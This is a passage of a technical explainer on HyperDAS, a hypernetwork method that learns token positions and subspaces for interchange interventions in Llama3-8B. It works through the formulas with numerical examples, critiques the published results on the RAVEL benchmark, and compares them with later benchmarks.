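HyperDAS also needs a score for leaving token b unchanged. No counterfactual token is involved, so it uses the base token's own hidden state:

g(b, none) = h_b

The score of each option is

S(b, c) = Σᵢ (eQᵢ) · (g(b, c)Kᵢ) / (32√4096)

The sum runs over 32 attention heads. Head i has two learned matrices, Qᵢ and Kᵢ, which reduce e and g(b, c) to 128 numbers each. The dot product of the two reduced vectors measures how well they match. Dividing by 32 averages over the heads, and dividing by √4096, or 64, keeps the scores in a moderate range.

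Two ten-token prompts have 100 possible pairs of token positions, one from each prompt. HyperDAS computes 110 scores at once, one for each pair and ten for no intervention. DAS would need a separate training run for each pair, which would take about 14 hours for one concept at one layer.

The two hidden states occupy different halves of F's input, so F can treat them differently. HyperDAS may therefore select one token of a name in the base prompt and another token of the same name in the counterfactual prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that a method that has really located a concept should read and overwrite it in the same place, so they also trained a symmetric variant in which the two hidden states enter F in random order.

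### From scores to a mixture

During training, HyperDAS does not commit to one pair. It converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 with a softmax:

G(b, c) = exp S(b, c) / ( exp S(b, none) + Σ_c′ exp S(b, c′) )

The weight for no intervention, G(b, none), has the same denominator, with exp S(b, none) on top. HyperDAS then mixes the hidden states for each base token in proportion to the weights:

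h̃_b = G(b, none) · h_b + Σ_c G(b, c) · ĥ_c

The mixture h̃_b replaces the counterfactual hidden state in the DAS formula. If G(b, none) is 1, the mixture equals h_b, so the intervention leaves h_b unchanged. If G(b, c) is 1 for some counterfactual token c, the intervention takes its values entirely from that token.

For each base token, the weights over all the counterfactual tokens and the option of no intervention add up to 1. Sun and colleagues call the softmax "column-wise", but they define G with a row for each base token, and their mixture formula only produces a weighted average if each row adds up to 1. Their sparsity loss also penalises any counterfactual token whose total weight over the base tokens exceeds 1, which could never happen if the softmax fixed those totals at 1. "Column-wise" probably refers to the layout in one of the paper's figures, where the weights for no intervention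 form a row instead of a column.

A small example with invented scores shows the calculation. The base tokens are "nna" and "is", and the counterfactual tokens are "love" and "Paris".

| Score S | "love" | "Paris" | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nna" | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| "is" | −2 | 1 | 3 |

For "nna", the exponentials of the three scores are 1, 20.09 and 2.72, which add to 23.80. Dividing each by this total gives the first row of weights, and the second row is computed the same way.

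| Weight G | "love" | "Paris" | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nna" | 0.042 | 0.844 | 0.114 |
| "is" | 0.006 | 0.118 | 0.876 |

The mixture for "nna" is mostly the hidden state at "Paris". If one entry of the hidden state is 2 at "nna", 0 at "love" and 10 at "Paris", then that entry of the mixture is 0.114 × 2 + 0.042 × 0 + 0.844 × 10 = 8.67. The mixture for "is" stays close to the original hidden state.

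The mixture makes the choice of tokens differentiable, as DiffMask's gates do for masking. The effect of a score on the mixture is

∂h̃_b / ∂S(b, c) = G(b, c) · (ĥ_c − h̃_b)

Raising a counterfactual token's score moves the mixture towards that token's hidden state, by an amount that depends on the token's current weight. When that weight is near 0, the score gets almost no gradient, so HyperDAS may be slow to return to a position that it gave a very low weight early in training.

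HyperDAS learns to select token positions without labels for the correct ones. As in DAS, the loss compares the target model's output after the intervention with RAVEL's label. The gradient passes back through the frozen layers above l to the mixture, then to the scores and the encoder.

### A binary choice at test time

At test time, HyperDAS replaces the weights with zeros and ones, because a mixture of several tokens' hidden states is hard to interpret as the location of a concept. A pair gets a 1 if its weight is the highest in both its row and its column, and a 0 otherwise. A base token stays unchanged if none of its pairs gets a 1.

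In the example, HyperDAS selects the pair "nna" and "Paris" because its weight, 0.844, is the highest in both its row and its column. The token "is" also has its highest weight with "Paris", but that weight is only 0.118, so HyperDAS does not select the pair. "Love" has its highest weight with "nna", but "nna" has a higher weight with "Paris", so HyperDAS does not select that pair either.

| Binary weight | "love" | "Paris" | No intervention |
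|---|---|---|---|
| "nna" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "is" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The intervention now takes all its values from "Paris", so the entry that was 8.67 in the mixture becomes 10.

The published rule is ambiguous about whether the weight for no intervention counts when HyperDAS looks for the highest weight in a row. The result here is the same either way, but it would differ if the score for leaving "nna" unchanged were 4 instead of 1. The weights for "nna" would then be 0.013 for "love", 0.265 for "Paris" and 0.721 for no intervention. HyperDAS would make no change if the no-intervention weight counts, but would still swap "nna" with "Paris" if it doesn't. Under the second reading, HyperDAS swaps at least one pair in every prompt, because the highest weight among all the pairs is also the highest in its row and column.

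The formulas also limit how many pairs HyperDAS can select. F is linear, and so is the comparison with the concept encoding, so the score of a pair is the sum of one term for the base token and one for the counterfactual token:

S(b, c) = α_b + β_c

In the example, α is 0 for "nna" and −2 for "is", while β is 0 for "love" and 3 for "Paris". Every row has its highest pair weight in the column of the counterfactual token with the largest β. So unless there is a tie, only one pair can be the highest in both its row and its column.

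Sun and colleagues nevertheless report that HyperDAS selects multiple tokens 53% of the time. They may have counted tokens with substantial weights before the binary step, or their code may include a non-linear operation missing from the formulas. Under the published formulas, HyperDAS chooses the best source and the best destination separately, and cannot match each part of one name with the corresponding part of another.

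### The sparsity loss

During training, HyperDAS can copy the hidden state at "Paris" into many base tokens at once, but at test time it can use only one. A solution that depends on several copies could therefore have a low training loss but fail when the binary rule removes all but one of them.

Sun and colleagues add a sparsity loss to discourage such solutions. For each counterfactual token c, let T_c be its total weight over all base tokens:

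T_c = Σ_b G(b, c)

L_sparse = (1/C) · Σ_c ( T_c if T_c > 1, otherwise 0 )

C is the number of counterfactual tokens. In the example, "Paris" has a total of 0.844 + 0.118 = 0.962 and "love" has a total of 0.048. Neither exceeds 1, so the loss is 0. If "is" had the same scores as "nna", the total for "Paris" would be 1.688 and the loss would be 1.688 / 2 = 0.844. Gradient descent would then reduce the weights on "Paris" until they no longer added up to more than 1.

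The full training loss is

L = L_RAVEL + λ · L_sparse

where L_RAVEL is the cross-entropy between the target model's output after the intervention and the correct output. The weight λ is 0 for the first half of training and then rises linearly to 1.5. If the rise lasts until the final step, λ is 0.75 after three quarters of training. Sun and colleagues trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, so the penalty starts in the middle of the third.

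For a single HyperDAS trained on all five entity types, Sun and colleagues used values of λ from 0.75 to 1.5 and again started the increase after half of the steps. The delay lets HyperDAS find a stable solution with soft weights before the penalty pushes it towards selecting single tokens. An early penalty could push a useful position's weight close to 0, where the gradient is too small to bring it back quickly.

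HyperDAS takes the weighted interchange intervention from Boundless DAS but applies the weights to tokens instead of the dimensions of a rotated hidden state. Both methods have a similar mismatch between training and testing. In Boundless DAS, Wu and colleagues reduce it by gradually lowering a temperature, which pushes each weight towards 0 or 1.

The sparsity loss has no such effect on individual weights. If all four pairs in the example had a weight of 0.5, the weights for each counterfactual token would sum to 1 and the loss would be 0, even though HyperDAS would not have favored any pair over the others. This may be why Sun and colleagues got mixtures of many hidden states when λ was too large.

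### The layer is still a manual choice

HyperDAS searches over token positions but not layers. Its encoder uses hidden states from every layer, but the scores and the intervention use only layer l, which the researcher sets before training. Trying another layer requires training HyperDAS again. Sun and colleagues did this for the city data at every second layer of Llama3-8B, and their main results come from the best layer between 10 and 15.

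A concept may also span several layers. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of DAS and MDAS that intervene on a few adjacent layers, with a separate subspace for each layer. The models had to name an entity's class, such as "city" for Amsterdam. Intervening on several layers improved the balance between changing the class and preserving other facts, such as Amsterdam's country. A person still has to choose the token position and the range of layers for these versions. HyperDAS selects the positions itself but can intervene on only one layer.

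## HyperDAS: building the subspace and swapping its contents

After HyperDAS pairs "nna" with "Paris", it must still select which part of the hidden state to copy. Sun and colleagues tested a version that copies whole hidden states instead of a subspace. On RAVEL's cities, this version had a Cause score of 0.8 and an Iso score of 97.4, while the full HyperDAS scored 70.8 and 93.9. An intervention that did nothing would score about the same as the whole-state version, so that version had probably learned to leave most tokens unchanged.

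### One reflection in place of a new matrix

DAS represents a subspace by a matrix R with k rows of d numbers, and learns a separate R for each concept. HyperDAS has to produce R from the concept encoding e. Sun and colleagues use k = 128 and d = 4,096, so R has 524,288 entries. A hypernetwork with 4,096 units in its last hidden layer would need about 2.1 billion weights in its output layer to output R.

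The rows of R also have to be orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Otherwise, the DAS formula would not swap coordinates. If R had a single row of length 2, R and Rᵀ would each double the difference between the two hidden states, and the intervention would move the base state four times as far as it should. A network's raw output would almost never be orthonormal.

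HyperDAS avoids both problems by generating one vector, v, and using it to transform a matrix R′ that all concepts share:

v = MLP(e)

H = I − 2vvᵀ / (vᵀv)

R = R′H

Here MLP is a multilayer perceptron and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. H is a Householder transformation. It acts like a mirror at right angles to v, flipping the sign of the part of a vector that lies along v and leaving the rest unchanged.

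Reflections preserve lengths and angles, so if the rows of R′ are orthonormal, the rows of R are too. To check this, write s for vᵀv and note that H equals its own transpose:

HHᵀ = (I − 2vvᵀ/s)(I − 2vvᵀ/s) = I − 4vvᵀ/s + 4v(vᵀv)vᵀ/s² = I

RRᵀ = R′HHᵀR′ᵀ = R′R′ᵀ = I

This holds for every nonzero v. The swap requires the rows of R to be orthonormal. Sun and colleagues write that the columns are orthogonal, but a matrix with 128 rows cannot have 4,096 orthonormal columns.

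The vector v has 4,096 entries, 128 times fewer than R. With the same assumed hidden layer, the final layer needs 16.8 million weights instead of 2.1 billion. HyperDAS does not have to construct the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix H either, because

R = R′ − 2(R′v)vᵀ / (vᵀv)

This takes about 2 million arithmetic operations. Gram–Schmidt, a standard procedure for making rows orthonormal, would take about 134 million on a generated matrix the same size as R.

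Networks that output reflection vectors are older than HyperDAS. In *Improving Variational Auto-Encoders using Householder Flow* (2016), the encoder of a variational autoencoder generates a chain of these vectors, using a linear layer to compute each one from the one before, whereas HyperDAS generates only one vector.

### A swap in three dimensions

Suppose hidden states have three entries and the subspace has one dimension, with R′ = (1, 0, 0). Swapping along R′ would replace the first entry of the base state. For one concept, the hypernetwork outputs v = (1, −1, 0). Then vᵀv = 2, and H has the rows (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying by H exchanges the first two entries of a vector, so R = R′H = (0, 1, 0).

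Let the base state be h = (2, 5, 1) and the counterfactual state ĥ = (7, 3, 9). The swap works as follows:

1. The coordinates along R are Rh = 5 and Rĥ = 3.
2. The difference is 3 − 5 = −2.
3. Rᵀ turns this difference into the vector (0, −2, 0).
4. Adding it to h gives the patched state (2, 3, 1).

Only the second entry has changed, and it now has its counterfactual value. Without the reflection, the result would have been (7, 5, 1).

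Reflecting both hidden states, swapping along R′, and reflecting the result back gives the same answer. In the example, the reflected states are (5, 2, 1) and (3, 7, 9). Swapping the first entry gives (3, 2, 1), which reflects back to (2, 3, 1). HyperDAS therefore swaps the same coordinates for every concept, and the hypernetwork controls only the reflection applied before and after the swap.

### Which subspaces a single reflection can reach

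Sun and colleagues describe the reflection as a way to select a subspace dynamically. The algebra shows that it allows little choice of subspace, a limit they do not discuss.

A reflection leaves every direction perpendicular to v unchanged. In a 128-dimensional subspace, the directions perpendicular to a given v span at least 127 dimensions. Every subspace that HyperDAS generates therefore shares at least 127 of its 128 dimensions with the subspace of R′, and the choice of v can change at most one.

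A four-dimensional example shows the restriction. Let R′ have the rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), which select the first two entries of a hidden state. With v = (0, 1, −1, 0), R selects the first and third entries. No v makes R select the third and fourth, because that would require replacing both dimensions, and one reflection can replace only one. The three-dimensional example has no such restriction, since one reflection can turn any single direction into any other.

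The subspaces for any two concepts share at least 126 of their 128 dimensions. If each of RAVEL's six city attributes had its own fixed v, all six subspaces would share at least 122 dimensions, and HyperDAS would swap those whichever attribute the description named. Sun and colleagues suggest that HyperDAS can separate attributes because it assigns them to different subspaces. Under the published formula, those subspaces could differ in only a few directions. That may be enough, because even one real number can in principle distinguish the 158 countries in RAVEL. But most of the 128 dimensions would then have little to do with the particular concept.

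The vector v, and therefore the subspace, can differ between two examples with the same attribute description because the concept encoding also depends on the base and counterfactual prompts. This makes HyperDAS more flexible, but it also means there may be no single "country" subspace to find.

More reflections would relax the restriction. In *Efficient Orthogonal Parametrisation of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Householder Reflections*, Mhammedi, Hellicar and colleagues (2016) prove that a product of n reflections can produce any n × n orthogonal matrix, if the last one is reduced to a choice of sign. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of reflections, so they use that number to trade flexibility against speed. In HyperDAS, each extra reflection could replace one more dimension of the subspace. Reaching every 128-dimensional subspace would take 128 reflections, whose vectors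 would have 524,288 entries in total, as many as R.

Sun and colleagues tried subspaces of 32 to 2,048 dimensions and used 128, about 3% of the 4,096 available. For DAS and MDAS on Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048, and found that 512 or 2,048 worked better for most attributes. In their experiments, larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, as expected when an intervention copies more of the counterfactual state. In HyperDAS, increasing k enlarges only the part of the subspace that concepts share, because one reflection can still replace only one dimension.

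HyperDAS also works only for concepts that the target model represents linearly, a limitation that Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model encoded one concept in the direction of a two-entry hidden state and another in its length. The base state is (3, 4), with length 5, and the counterfactual state is (0, 10), with length 10. Transferring only the length should give (6, 8). Swapping the whole state gives (0, 10), which also changes the direction, and no swap along a single line gives (6, 8). Generating a different v does not help, because v only reflects one line onto another.

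### The forward pass in order

With the encoder, the token scores and the subspace in place, HyperDAS processes an example as follows:

1. Run the target model on the base and counterfactual prompts and store the hidden states from every layer.
2. Encode the description with the hypernetwork's eight transformer blocks, which also draw on the stored hidden states that the mask leaves visible. Keep the vector at the last token as the concept encoding e.
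3. Use e to score every pair of base and counterfactual tokens at layer l, along with the option of leaving each base token unchanged.
4. Convert the scores into weights. At test time, replace the weights with zeros and ones.
5. For each base token b, use the weights to mix its own hidden state h_b with the counterfactual hidden states. The result is h̃_b.
6. Compute v = MLP(e) and reflect R′ to get R.
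7. At layer l, replace each h_b with h_b + Rᵀ(Rh̃_b − Rh_b).
8. Run the layers above l on the altered hidden states and read the prediction for the next token.

The layers up to l give the same results as in step 1, so the target model does not need to compute them again.

### The training loss

The loss compares the prediction from step 8 with RAVEL's label y:

L_RAVEL = CE( M with h_b ← h_b + Rᵀ(Rh̃_b − Rh_b) for every base token b, run on x̄ ; y )

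As in the DAS loss, M is the target model, x̄ is the base prompt and CE is the cross-entropy. Training adjusts the hypernetwork that produces R and h̃_b, whereas DAS training adjusts R itself for one concept at one site. HyperDAS may inherit a bias from DAS. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that cross-entropy training favours subspaces whose swap changes the output more than swapping the whole hidden state does.

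As in RAVEL's evaluation, y is the counterfactual entity's value if the description matches the question in the base prompt (a Cause example), and the base entity's value if it does not (an Iso example). Iso examples train HyperDAS to leave other attributes unchanged.

For example, the description might be "the country of a city" and the counterfactual prompt "Tokyo is a large city". The label is "Japan" for the base prompt "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Europe" for "Paris is a city in the continent of". The mask hides everything from the word "country" or "continent" onwards, so the visible words are the same in both cases and HyperDAS has to make the same intervention. Its loss can be low on both only if that intervention changes the country and preserves the continent.

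Suppose that after the intervention, the target model gives "Japan" a probability of 0.8 on the country prompt but gives "Europe" only 0.1 on the continent prompt. The losses are −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and −ln 0.1 = 2.30. Most of the loss comes from the unwanted change to the continent, so reducing it requires a subspace that transfers less information about the continent.

Such a subspace may not exist. Huang and colleagues point out that a city's country determines its continent. If the target model computes the continent from the country in the layers above l, changing the country to Japan will also change the continent to Asia.

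The table shows how many Cause and Iso examples Sun and colleagues used for training.

| Entity type | Cause examples | Iso examples | Share of Cause examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 34,899 | 49,500 | 41% |
| Nobel laureate | 39,771 | 44,628 | 47% |
| Physical object | 49,114 | 35,285 | 58% |
| Occupation | 54,444 | 29,052 | 65% |
| Verb | 70,003 | 14,396 | 83% |

MDAS gives the Cause loss and the average Iso loss equal weight. The HyperDAS loss has no separate weights for the two, so their balance depends on the mix of examples, unless Sun and colleagues balanced the mix when they built training batches. The data cover 20 of RAVEL's 23 attributes, omitting the gender bias of occupations and the definition and pronunciation of verbs. Only two verb attributes remain, the past tense and the singular, so an intervention on one has only the other to preserve.

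The gradient splits at the altered hidden states. One part passes through h̃_b and updates the layers that score the token pairs, and the other passes through R and updates the multilayer perceptron that generates v. Both parts reach the concept encoding, so they also train the transformer that produces it.

HyperDAS can learn a subspace only from tokens on which it intervenes at least partly. If it assigns all of a token's weight to "no intervention", Rh̃_b − Rh_b is 0 for any R, so that token contributes no gradient to v.

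Sun and colleagues call R′ "fixed" but do not say whether training updates it. They introduce it as the matrix from DAS, which learns its matrix by gradient descent, so "fixed" probably means that R′ is the same for every concept and prompt. If R′ kept its random initial values, at least 127 of the 128 dimensions would point in arbitrary directions. Together, these dimensions would account for only about 3% of the squared difference between two hidden states on average. Most of the intervention's effect would then probably depend on the one direction that v can change. If training updates R′, the shared dimensions can adapt to all the concepts in the training data.

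## What HyperDAS achieved on RAVEL and what it cost

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on RAVEL with Llama3-8B as the target model. A separate HyperDAS for each of the five entity types gave an average Disentangle score of 84.7, while a single HyperDAS for all five scored 80.7. MDAS, the best earlier method on the benchmark, scored 76.0 with interventions at the last token of the entity's name.

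### Scores by entity type

The table compares MDAS with the separate HyperDAS models. The last column gives the gain in Disentangle score.

| Entity type | MDAS Cause | MDAS Iso | HyperDAS Cause | HyperDAS Iso | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | 74.3 | 79.6 | 93.0 | 98.9 | 19.0 |
| City | 55.8 | 77.9 | 70.8 | 93.9 | 15.5 |
| Occupation | 50.7 | 88.1 | 50.4 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Physical object | 85.0 | 97.9 | 92.7 | 97.2 | 3.5 |
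| Nobel laureate | 56.0 | 93.5 | 55.4 | 95.1 | 0.5 |

Verbs and cities account for almost four fifths of the total gain. The gain is largest on verbs, but the verb data cover only two attributes, the fewest of any category.

MDAS had a slightly higher Cause score for laureates and occupations, and a slightly higher Iso score for physical objects. If every test example counts equally, these differences amount to about 40, 5 and 25 examples, so the two methods are nearly equal on those scores.

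For laureates and occupations, both methods changed the targeted attribute only about half the time. The binary choice of tokens at test time may partly explain the result for occupations. Sun and colleagues report a Disentangle score of about 94 for HyperDAS on occupations with soft weights, whereas the binary scores in the table average 74.8. The two figures may come from different data, but a gap of 19 points suggests that many interventions worked only as mixtures of several tokens.

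The test prompts are all new, but nearly every entity in them, including all 928 laureates, also appears in the training data. The scores therefore measure how well HyperDAS handles new wording and give little evidence of how well it handles new entities. Huang and colleagues found that MDAS on Llama2-7B scored 5.5 points lower on unseen entities than on unseen prompt templates.

Sun and colleagues also trained and tested HyperDAS on the same attributes, so they did not test it on the description of a new attribute, where a hypernetwork could save the most work.

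### One model for all types, and the symmetric variants

The next table gives Disentangle scores for every version, including the symmetric ones, which discourage HyperDAS from reading a concept at one token and writing it at another.

| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS, one per type | HyperDAS, one for all | Symmetric, one per type | Symmetric, one for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | 77.0 | 96.0 | 91.4 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
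| City | 66.9 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 83.9 | 55.8 |
| Occupation | 69.4 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 68.1 | 51.7 |
| Physical object | 91.5 | 95.0 | 93.7 | 96.2 | 60.5 |
| Nobel laureate | 74.8 | 75.3 | 69.8 | 73.8 | 50.4 |
| Published average | 76.0 | 84.7 | 80.7 | 76.9 | 54.8 |

The published average for the single HyperDAS seems to be wrong, since its scores for the five types average 81.7. Both figures are above the MDAS average, but the single model scored five points below MDAS on laureates. It did better than the separate model on occupations, with a higher Cause score (75.7 compared with 50.4) but a lower Iso score (82.1 compared with 99.1).

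The symmetric models scored almost eight points lower on average than the asymmetric ones, mostly because they did much worse on verbs. Over the other four entity types, the symmetric models averaged 80.5 and the asymmetric ones 81.8. The symmetric models scored slightly higher for cities and physical objects.

Training one symmetric model on all types failed. Its Iso scores ranged from 94.7 to 99.3, but its Cause scores ranged only from 2.0 to 21.6, so it had mostly learned to leave the target model's output unchanged.

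### Which layers and tokens HyperDAS chose

On the city data, HyperDAS outscored MDAS at every layer Sun and colleagues tried. Both methods did best around layer 15, so a researcher could probably use MDAS, which needs less computation, to choose the layer for HyperDAS.

They then looked at which pair of tokens received the largest weight at an early, a middle and a late layer. In the counterfactual prompt, HyperDAS consistently chose a token of the city's name. The choice in the base prompt depended on the layer:

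- At layer 7, it was erratic. HyperDAS often picked the marker at the start of the text or an unrelated word, such as the "is" after the name.
- At layer 15, HyperDAS usually picked a token of the name, in line with earlier research on where models store facts about entities.
- At layer 29, it often picked punctuation, such as the opening brace in prompts written in JSON, a data format.

Sun and colleagues note that earlier work had not found attributes stored in syntax tokens. HyperDAS's selection of these tokens is weak evidence that they store attributes, because every example has a token pair with the largest weight, even if HyperDAS gives most of the weight to making no intervention. The mask also hides the end of the base prompt, where a model has likely gathered the information for its answer by layer 29, so HyperDAS can only select earlier tokens.

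For three-token city names, the asymmetric version read from the last token of the name in at least 95% of counterfactual prompts, but usually wrote to the second-to-last token in the base prompt. This mismatch casts doubt on whether HyperDAS had found a single place where the model stores the attribute. The symmetric version tended to use the last token in both prompts.

MDAS also intervenes at the last token, but it scored 66.9 on cities while the symmetric HyperDAS scored 83.9, so a better choice of position cannot explain most of the gain. The test without cross-attention suggests that access to the prompts' hidden states accounts for some of it. The rest could come from training on all six city attributes together or from intervening on several tokens. Sun and colleagues did not train a HyperDAS with fixed positions, a comparison that would have helped separate these explanations.

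According to the HyperDAS paper, HyperDAS selected several tokens in 53% of cases. MDAS always uses one token, and its score of 91.5 on physical objects shows that one can be enough.

### The geometry of the reflection vectors

HyperDAS builds its subspace by reflecting a shared matrix along a generated vector. Sun and colleagues collected these vectors for the city data and measured their average cosine similarity within and between attributes. All the vectors were similar, but those for the same attribute were more similar than those for different attributes. The vectors from correct predictions formed a cluster for each attribute when plotted in two dimensions.

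Even when two vectors are very similar, their subspaces may still differ in a useful way. Two reflections whose vectors are θ degrees apart differ by a rotation of 2θ degrees in one plane. For example, vectors 10 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.985, but their reflections differ by a 20-degree rotation.

The vectors for latitude and longitude were almost the same. If the subspaces are also nearly the same, swapping a city's latitude will tend to change its longitude. Since these two attributes were also hard to separate in Llama2-7B, the overlap may reflect how the Llama models store location. It could also come from the hypernetwork, which may generate similar vectors because the two descriptions are similar. Sun and colleagues report scores only by entity type, so their scores don't show how well HyperDAS distinguishes latitude from longitude.

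### Compute and memory

HyperDAS needed 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS to train for one epoch on the country attribute of cities. It used about 469,000 trillion arithmetic operations, while MDAS used about 194,000 trillion.

The comparison leaves out the computation MDAS would need to find the right token position. If a researcher had to try three positions, MDAS would need about 581,000 trillion operations, more than HyperDAS. HyperDAS therefore saves computation when the position is unknown, but uses more when the last token of the name is a safe choice.

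Adding attributes probably does not change the ratio much, because both methods need training examples for each attribute. HyperDAS would gain a large advantage if it could handle a new attribute without more training.

Starting from a trained language model did not reduce the computing resources needed either. Sun and colleagues copied Llama3-8B's parameters into most of the hypernetwork and found no significant difference in training loss compared with a random start.

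Memory use depends on the number of attributes, n. The target model takes 16 GB. HyperDAS adds 52 GB however many attributes it covers, while MDAS adds 4.1 GB for each:

HyperDAS: 16 + 52 = 68 GB

MDAS: 16 + 4.1n GB

The two are equal when n = 52 / 4.1, or about 12.7.

| Attributes | MDAS | HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1 GB | 68 GB |
| 6 (all city attributes) | 40.6 GB | 68 GB |
| 12 | 65.2 GB | 68 GB |
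| 13 | 69.3 GB | 68 GB |
| 23 (all of RAVEL) | 110.3 GB | 68 GB |

This advantage exists only if the researcher trains MDAS on all the attributes at once. Training on one attribute at a time never takes more than 20.1 GB. The finished matrices take up at most 64 MB each, so most of the 4.1 GB is probably working memory that the next attribute can reuse.

The memory saving also applies only to the single HyperDAS for all entity types. No entity type has more than six attributes, so each of the separate models that produced the score of 84.7 needs more memory than MDAS does for the same attributes.

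### Later benchmarks

MIB, the 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, includes a reduced version of RAVEL that covers the country, continent and language of cities. Half of the prompts are about the targeted attribute and half are about another one, so an intervention that did nothing would score about 50%.

The organisers of a shared task at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop, which focuses on analysing language models, then invited teams to improve on these results. The table shows the percentage of correct outputs for Llama-3.1-8B at each method's best layer. The first four rows come from Mueller and colleagues and the last two from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

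| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Mask over sparse autoencoder features | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Mask over neurons | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS with a tanh function | 89 | 79 | 79 |
| DAS with a non-linear network | 89 | 78 | 79 |

Mueller and colleagues were not surprised that DAS did best, because it was the only method in their comparison that used labels to learn the features themselves. The masks used labels only to choose among existing neurons or features.

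DAS did not score highest on every test. In a test that looked for the variable recording whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers, DAS reached 35% at its best layer in Gemma-2-2B, while a mask over neurons reached 43%. Mueller and colleagues consider all the Gemma results on this test to be at chance level, and suggest that the model may have no such variable or may represent it non-linearly.

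One team submitted two methods to this part of the shared task, both of them extensions of DAS. The simpler one passes the features through tanh, a function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The other first passes the hidden state x through a small network:

h = GeLU(W_u x)

x̂ = tanh(W_d h)

W_u and W_d are learned matrices, and GeLU is a smooth version of ReLU. On the three city attributes, both methods scored about 10 points above DAS on average. They made little difference elsewhere. On the carrying test in Llama-3.1-8B, the tanh version matched DAS at 65%. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were at most three points at the best layer.

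The small network made no clear difference compared with tanh alone. According to the shared task's organisers, it is also active only during training. If this makes the final intervention linear, the improvement may come from finding better directions and would not show that the attributes are non-linear. The organisers call for more controls, since a flexible function may learn a variable that the target model does not use.

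Methods that learn features without labels have also improved. On Llama-3.1-8B, the region-based method of Shafran and colleagues scored half a point above DAS on continents and less than two points below it on countries and languages. In Gemma-2-2B, the centres of the regions were enough for the city attributes. But on multiple-choice questions, using only the centres reduced the score from 80% to 39%, so the variation within each region mattered there.

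### Why the scores are not comparable

Neither MIB nor the shared task included HyperDAS, and Shafran and colleagues cite it without testing it. Its score of 82.4 for cities is close to the non-linear methods' average of 82, but the experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | HyperDAS experiments on cities | MIB and the shared task |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Llama3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| City attributes | 6 | 3 |
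| Score | Average of Cause and Iso | Share of outputs that match the prediction |
| Training of the main method | 5 epochs on 84,399 examples | 1 epoch on about 30,000 examples (DAS) |
| Positions for the baseline | Last token of the name | Last token of the name or of the prompt |

The HyperDAS experiments cover six attributes, including latitude and longitude, which are especially hard to separate and are absent from MIB. The baselines also differ. Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively for the best training settings, so part of the 10-point gain over DAS might disappear with better tuning.

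A direct comparison would be possible, because the MIB leaderboard is still open and the shared task accepted both custom code and methods that choose different token positions for each prompt.

### Replications and later use

Sun and colleagues presented HyperDAS at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. No one appears to have published a replication, and their results cover only Llama3-8B and the attributes in RAVEL. HyperSteer, the main successor, uses a similar hypernetwork to steer a model's output instead of locating concepts.

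Researchers still use DAS to locate concepts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to Llama-3.1-8B to study how the model calculates with months, weekdays and hours. Each task used only 3,584 pairs of training prompts and an eight-dimensional subspace. The researchers already knew from exploratory runs that a point inside layer 18, between the attention heads and the MLP, was important. They tried 18 combinations of training settings on the weekday task and used the best one for every task.

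HyperDAS would have offered little with so few concepts and a known site. It is better suited to studying dozens of concepts whose positions vary from prompt to prompt, but so far only RAVEL has provided the labelled examples for such a test.

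## Whether the method finds a feature or creates one

When HyperDAS makes Llama3-8B answer "France" when asked which country Vienna is in, it may have found the part of the hidden state that the model uses for a city's country. It may also have pushed the model towards "France" through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. The training loss cannot distinguish these cases, because it rewards any intervention that produces RAVEL's label. Sun and colleagues warn that supervised interpretability methods can give such false positives.

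HyperDAS has more ways to create a feature than DAS does, because it can attend to hidden states from layers above the one it changes. In principle, it could compute the new answer from the late layers and write it into an earlier one. GraphMask's predictor cannot do this, since it never reads later states.

### Shortcuts during training

The mask on the base prompt stops HyperDAS from skipping the intervention whenever the question and the description concern different attributes. But it does not hide the two cities or the description, which together determine the new answer. An intervention that only favours this answer could pass RAVEL's tests. Suppose the model gives "Austria" a score of 10 and "France" a score of 7 on a country prompt, and gives "Europe" 10 and "France" 2 on a continent prompt. Adding 5 to the score of "France" on both prompts changes the first answer to "France" and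 leaves the second at "Europe". This would count as a success for both Cause and Iso, even though the intervention has not changed the model's representation of Vienna's country. Such an intervention works less well when two attributes have similar answers, as latitude and longitude do, so separate scores for those two would be informative.

The sparsity loss addresses another shortcut. Sun and colleagues compared three versions of HyperDAS on the same pair of occupation prompts:

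- Without the sparsity loss, HyperDAS copied the last token of the counterfactual occupation into most of the base tokens.
- With a moderate sparsity loss, it concentrated on a few token pairs.
- With too much, it blended all the hidden states together, which Sun and colleagues consider closer to steering or editing the model than to interpreting it.

All three versions had a Disentangle score of about 94 with soft weights, even though two of them had failed to locate anything. The difference appeared only when Sun and colleagues forced a one-to-one choice of tokens at test time. The first version then did poorly and the third failed completely.

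The one-to-one rule is a safeguard, but it limits only how many tokens HyperDAS can change, not what HyperDAS writes into the token it selects.

### Reading at one token and writing at another

For three-token city names, the asymmetric HyperDAS usually reads from the last token of one name but writes to the second-to-last token of the other. This mismatch has an innocent explanation, since nothing in the training loss requires the two tokens to match. The best token to read from is the one with the most information, probably the last, because it can draw on the whole name. When writing, the method needs a token where a change has the right effect on the output. Changing the second-to-last token can have this effect because later tokens can attend to it in the layers above.

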